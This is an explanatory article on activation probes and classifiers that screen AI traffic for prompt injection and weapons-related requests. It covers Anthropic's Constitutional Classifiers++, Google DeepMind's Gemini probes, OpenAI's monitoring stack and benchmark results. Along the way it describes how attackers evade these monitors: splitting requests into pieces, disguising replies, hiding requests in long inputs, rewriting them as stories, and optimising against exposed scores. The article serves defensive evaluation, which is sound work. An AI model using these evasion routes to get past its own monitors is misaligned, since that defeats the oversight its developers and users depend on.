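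*WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares 12 detectors, some for text and some for images, of attacks on agents that browse the web. It matches 991 malicious pieces of text with 2,707 benign ones from the same categories, such as comments, emails and image captions, so that a detector cannot succeed just by, say, flagging every email.

The best single text detector used GPT-4o to judge whether a text contained a malicious instruction. It caught 96% of the attacks in one set of interface text and 61% of those in comments, but only 1% of those in pop-ups. It caught none of the 390 malicious texts meant to steer the agent without an explicit instruction. Detectors that look for instructions can therefore miss attacks that rely on false information, and can also flag harmless instructions.

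The text detector most like a probe was a logistic regression on the output of a small language model. After training on general prompt injections, it caught none of the attacks. After training on the attacks in comments, it caught 90% of other attacks in comments but still none of the other kinds. As in Fomin's tests, success on familiar data was weak evidence of success on new data.

False alarms can also look rarer than they are, depending on what researchers count. When Liu and colleagues combined the five text detectors and raised an alarm if any of them did, they flagged 2.48% of benign comments. A page in their data had 6.717 comments on average. If false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one on such a page is

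1 − (1 − 0.0248)<sup>6.717</sup> ≈ 0.155.

An agent that stopped whenever a comment set off the alarm would then abandon about 15.5% of harmless pages.

A high score on fixed attacks also says little about attackers who optimise against a detector, since they can often defeat it.

### Controls for a convincing study

A study that claims to detect manipulation should include these controls:

- Test on datasets and kinds of attack that are absent from training, and report each result separately. An average can hide a dataset on which the detector catches nothing.
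- Run simple baselines on the same data, including length, position, a text-only classifier and random directions.
- Compare each attack with benign text of the same length in the same place. Some of this text should be gibberish, and some should contain instructions that the agent ought to follow.
- Choose the layer and threshold on separate data. Then report false alarms per page or task, and how many tasks the agent still completes.
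- Record which attacks succeed, and score the detector separately on successful and failed ones.
- To support a causal claim, change the signal inside the model and compare the effect with that of random changes of the same size.
- Include attacks that the researchers didn't write, and attackers who know about the detector and try to get past it.

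## Activation detectors in deployed systems

Anthropic and Google both use activation probes to screen traffic from millions of users for harmful requests. Attacks are rare in this traffic, but test sets often contain about as many attacks as benign inputs. In deployment, even a small false positive rate can therefore produce far more false alarms than correct detections.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

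Suppose that a million exchanges, each a prompt and the model's reply, include 100 attacks. A detector that catches 95% of attacks and flags 1% of benign exchanges raises

100 × 0.95 = 95 true alarms and 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999 false ones.

Fewer than one in a hundred flagged exchanges is an attack, so an application that refused all of them would refuse about 105 legitimate requests for each attack it stopped.

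A second detector could check only the flagged exchanges. If it had the same error rates as the first detector and its errors were independent, it would flag about 90 of the 95 attacks and only about 100 of the 9,999 false alarms. Nearly half of the remaining alarms would be real, but the system would miss about five more attacks.

In practice, the two detectors' errors are correlated, because the same inputs tend to mislead both. For example, a probe and a language model may both flag a microbiology student's question about how a toxin works. If the second detector also flagged 30% of the first one's false alarms, about 3,000 would remain instead of 100. Overlapping misses do less harm, since the pair would still catch 95 attacks if both detectors missed the same five.

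Checking in stages also saves money. In an early Anthropic study, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, calculate the cost as

*C*<sub>total</sub> = *C*<sub>1</sub> + *f* · *C*<sub>2</sub>,

where *C*<sub>1</sub> and *C*<sub>2</sub> are the costs of the two stages and *f* is the share of harmless inputs that reach the second. By their illustrative figures, a probe adds 0.1% to the cost of running the main model and a large separate classifier adds 25%. If 5% of inputs reach the classifier, the total is 0.1 + 0.05 × 25 = 1.35%.

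Some of their two-stage systems slightly outperformed the stronger classifier on its own, because the low-compute first stage removed harmless inputs that the classifier would have wrongly flagged. They warn that this advantage may disappear when people attack the system directly. If an attacker gets an input past the first stage, the stronger classifier never checks it.

### The probe in Constitutional Classifiers++

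Anthropic calls its filters constitutional classifiers because it trains them on synthetic conversations generated from written rules about what content is allowed. The earlier version used one classifier for prompts and another for replies. Attackers got past it by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces, or by making the model disguise its reply so that it made sense only when read with the prompt.

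*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt, and then put a linear probe in front of it. The probe and the classifier both screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

The probe scores each token as the model processes it. It joins the token's activations from all the model's layers into one long list, ψ<sub>*t*</sub>, and computes

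*z*<sub>*t*</sub> = **w** · ψ<sub>*t*</sub> + *b*.

During training, the researchers average these scores over a sliding window of *M* = 16 tokens:

*z̄*<sub>*t*</sub> = (1/*M*) Σ<sub>*k*=0</sub><sup>*M*−1</sup> *z*<sub>*t*−*k*</sub>.

If fifteen tokens score −2 and one scores 10, the average is −1.25, so a single odd token doesn't trigger the detector. The deployed system keeps a running average weighted toward recent tokens, because this requires storing only one number between tokens.

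Each training label applies to a whole exchange, which creates a problem for a detector that must judge every token. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless sentences and only one turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe's estimate towards 50% throughout the shared opening, even though nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by weighting the loss at each token:

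*L* = Σ<sub>*t*</sub> ω<sub>*t*</sub> · BCE(*y*, σ(*z̄*<sub>*t*</sub>)), with ω<sub>*t*</sub> = exp(*z̄*<sub>*t*</sub>/τ) / Σ<sub>*s*</sub> exp(*z̄*<sub>*s*</sub>/τ).

Here *y* is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one, σ is the logistic function, and BCE is the same cross-entropy loss Dong and colleagues used for their injection probes. The temperature τ, which is set to 1, controls how strongly the weights favour high-scoring tokens. In an exchange with only two tokens, scored −3 and 2, the weights would be about 0.007 and 0.993. In a harmful exchange, the probe can therefore give a harmless opening a low score with almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange, the same weights heavily penalise any confident alarm, which is useful because one alarm is enough to stop a reply.

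The researchers tested probes on Claude Sonnet 4 to see which parts of the design mattered. They used about 7,000 exchanges from human attackers whose work was not in the training data, and set each detector's threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against probes that read all layers, and probes that read fewer layers did worse. Averaging the scores and weighting the loss each helped, and using both worked best. A window of about 16 tokens worked better than much shorter or much longer ones.

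On this test, the probe almost matched a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small but complete language model, but the probe flagged more benign scientific requests. Combining their scores worked better than either alone, and their scores were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers. This suggests that the probe makes somewhat different errors from a classifier that reads text. The errors still can't be fully independent, because another constitutional classifier produced the probe's training labels, and the probe could have learned that classifier's mistakes.

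### Four versions of Anthropic's system

In the final design, the probe screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to the Haiku 4.5 classifier. The system then combines the two scores:

*z*<sub>final</sub> = 0.55 · *z*<sub>probe</sub> + 0.45 · *z*<sub>classifier</sub>.

Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic in December 2025 as a shadow deployment, in which a system scores real exchanges without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05%, or 500 exchanges in a million. If 100 of those million exchanges were attacks and the system caught them all, the other 400 flags would be false.

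Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, describes the 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries. The paper reports it as the rate for all traffic, so it includes any attacks the system correctly flagged. Neither figure shows how many attacks got through, because nobody knows how many the traffic contained.

Anthropic estimated that risk by paying people to attack each version of the system. The table shows the number of *high-risk* jailbreaks, which got the system to answer more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

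| Version | Computing cost, relative to the earlier system | Attack attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150% | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Small exchange classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5% | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

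The paper's headline 40-fold reduction in compute compares the last version with the single exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four versions. Compared with the version using two exchange classifiers, the reduction is about eightfold, which better measures the probe's contribution. The rest of the 40-fold reduction came from checking in stages, newer classifier models and better engineering. A separate test on stored exchanges found a 100-fold reduction relative to running the Haiku classifier on everything. According to Anthropic, the final system adds about 1% to compute, compared with 23.7% for its original classifiers.

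The probe version refuses slightly more traffic than the two versions before it. Anthropic reports an 87% drop in refusals, but that compares 0.05% with the 0.38% it published for the original system. In the table, the researchers' own implementation of the original system refused only 0.073%.

The attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and found one high-risk jailbreak. This is the lowest rate of the four versions, but one success is too few for a firm comparison. If the final version were as easy to break as the earliest, the attackers would have found an average of 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The versions also guarded different models, and Anthropic changed half of the questions and the rewards partway through. The results are good evidence that the probe made the system much cheaper to run, but only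 weak evidence that it made the system harder to break.

No participant found a universal jailbreak that got the model to answer all eight questions in that much detail. They also found none for the version with two exchange classifiers, but experts outside the bounty programme found one, using automated tools and substantial effort.

Anthropic says a model's internal representations are much harder for attackers to manipulate than its output. The red-teaming didn't test this directly, because participants attacked through the public API and couldn't optimise against the activations. Wen and colleagues optimised attacks against their own, much simpler probe, and it missed about half of them.

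### Why long inputs defeat averaging

Gemini accepts inputs of up to about a million tokens, so a request for help with a cyberattack might take up a few lines among several complete software projects. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) built probes to detect such requests in inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their findings informed the probes that Google has since put into public versions of Gemini.

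A simple probe scores every token and averages the scores. Suppose a harmful request has 20 tokens that score 5 each, and every harmless token scores −1. If the input also contains 20 harmless tokens, the average is 2. With 980 harmless tokens it is −0.88, and with a million it is almost exactly −1, the same as for a harmless input.

An attention probe learns to give more weight to telling tokens, but each harmless token still gets a little weight, and together a million of them can outweigh the request. One of the new designs, MultiMax, therefore takes the highest score instead of an average:

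score = Σ<sub>*h*</sub> max<sub>*j*</sub> (**v**<sub>*h*</sub> · **y**<sub>*j*</sub>).

Here **y**<sub>*j*</sub> is token *j*'s activation after passing through a small neural network, and each **v**<sub>*h*</sub> is a learned direction. Harmless text can't dilute a maximum, but a longer input has more tokens that could score high by chance. One MultiMax probe flagged 82% of long harmless inputs.

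The design the researchers selected is a compromise. It takes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten tokens, then uses the highest of these averages:

score = max<sub>*t*</sub> [Σ<sub>*j*</sub> α<sub>*j*</sub>*v*<sub>*j*</sub> / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> α<sub>*j*</sub>], for *j* from *t* − 9 to *t*,

where *v*<sub>*j*</sub> is the token's score and α<sub>*j*</sub> its weight. A harmful passage can dominate its own window however long the rest of the input is, while one stray token has less effect. The researchers also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its results, to search through about 2,500 designs.

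The table compares probes trained only on short inputs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers prompted to judge each input.

| Detector | Long benign inputs flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Attacks rewritten as stories missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Attention | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
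| MultiMax | 7.8% | 15.3% | 0.4% | 30.5% | 44.8% |
| Selected design | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| AlphaEvolve design | 1.7% | 9.7% | 4.8% | 32.1% | 27.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

The selected probe largely solves the problem of detecting attacks in long inputs, without training on any long examples. An attention probe trained on long inputs missed only 1.3% of long attacks, but it cost 22 times as much to train. The tests also differed from the training data in ways other than length, and the selected probe still missed about a quarter of attacks that built up over several turns and 42.5% of those rewritten as stories, roughly twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash.

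Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote each of those stories in a single attempt, without feedback from the probe. An attacker who could see the probe's score would probably do better. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their methods don't significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

### Combining the Gemini probe with a prompted model

The selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and 6.7% of benign security questions that resembled attacks. These rates would be too high for a system that refused every flagged request. Kramár and colleagues therefore used two thresholds. The system accepts inputs that score below the lower one, flags those above the upper one, and sends only the uncertain cases in between to a language model.

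Using the probe for most inputs and sending about 8% to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error score than using either alone, with a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted as ten times worse than a missed attack. One combination of the two did better than Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is more certain than the gain in accuracy.

The published Gemini probes read only the user's input. Anthropic's probe keeps running while the model generates text, which could help with cases like the bomb jailbreak of Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the model detected the harm only partway through its reply.

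### What a probe saves

A probe needs little extra computation because it uses activations the model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that probing every layer of a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation takes about 2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token. A separate model with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations per token, over 20,000 times as many. A probe can also score a reply while the model writes it, whereas a separate classifier adds at least a short delay.

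*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) estimates an even larger saving in computation, about a millionfold, for a probe that reads one layer of Llama-3.3-70B. The probe detects conversations in which the model's answer could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. The researchers trained it on synthetic examples and tested it on six other datasets, including medical records and conversations about mental health.

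The probe's average AUROC was above 0.91, comparable to that of language models with roughly 8 to 12 billion parameters. But at a false positive rate of 1%, it caught 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language model. In the example of a million exchanges, a detector with the probe's rates would catch 43 of the 100 attacks and raise 9,999 false alarms. Detection could be even harder in live traffic, because McKenzie and colleagues removed ambiguous cases from the test data.

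Single words caused some of the probe's mistakes. It classified a question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes, but no longer did so when the researchers deleted "emergency". Ethical-sounding phrases could also mislead it, as when a prompt advocated "responsible money laundering".

McKenzie and colleagues reduced the computation needed for monitoring by sending a language model only the cases that scored near the middle of the probe's range, then averaging the model's score with the probe's. With a fine-tuned model of 8 billion parameters, checking 40% of cases in this way worked as well as using that model on all of them. The probe also improved significantly after further training on as few as 32 examples from the setting where it would be used.

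### OpenAI's activation classifiers

Tillman and Mossing (2025) of OpenAI also studied ways to improve on a simple probe. Their paper, *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, describes prompted probing, in which a researcher gives the model a description of the monitoring task and then probes the resulting activations. This could make the relevant property easier to detect, but the model has to process extra text.

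OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the lowest layer of the company's internal monitoring, below a reviewing model, automated investigators and human responders. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the probes help track models' reasoning, tool use and possible safety violations in real time. OpenAI uses this monitoring to look for misbehaviour by its own models, whether or not an outsider's text caused it.

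### Harmful use is not the same as hijacking

The Anthropic and Gemini probes detect harmful requests and content, so they can trigger even when nobody has tried to manipulate the model. A user who plainly asks for help with a weapon should trigger Anthropic's probe even if the model would have refused, because the probe, like Latent Guard, detects harmfulness rather than refusal.

These probes can also miss manipulation unrelated to their subject. In the earlier example, an assistant reads a supplier's email and obeys a hidden instruction to forward the user's invoices. Neither the email nor the action involves weapons or hacking. A high-stakes probe might react to the financial documents, but it would probably react the same way if the user had asked the assistant to forward them.

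Even when a misuse probe detects that a hijacked agent is causing harm, it doesn't identify who gave the harmful instruction. If a web page makes a coding agent attack a server, the probe may detect the attack, but it raises the same alarm as it would if the user had requested the attack. An operator who treats every alarm as misuse by the user could suspend the account of someone whose agent was hijacked.

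The results for Anthropic's and Google's probes therefore don't show how well an internal detector of prompt injection would work in a live service. Probes such as those of Dong and colleagues are designed to detect prompt injection, but their results come from benchmarks. A deployed probe would need a very low false positive rate, because an agent can read hundreds of tool results in one task. Even at a rate of 0.05% per result, the probe would raise at least one false alarm in about 9.5% of tasks with 200 harmless results, if the alarms were independent. In those cases, a warning like the one in AGRI would do less harm than stopping the task.

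### Who can run an internal detector

Running a probe requires access to a model's activations, which usually only the developer has if the model is closed. A company that builds an email assistant on such a model receives text through an API, so it has to rely on the developer's detectors or examine the text.

The company could also probe a small open model that reads the agent's transcripts, as Dong and colleagues did. But this loses most of the saving, because the company has to run a second language model to get activations.

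A developer could instead return the probe's score with each reply. Customers could then set their own thresholds, for example a strict one for payments and a looser one for summaries. But an attacker with an ordinary account could use the same scores to refine an attack until it passed.

Anyone who hosts an open model can read its activations and train a probe on the documents and tools their own agent uses. They would have to retrain the probe whenever they changed the model, because its weights fit only the activations it learned from. Attackers can also download the model, build a similar probe and test their attacks against it before sending them.
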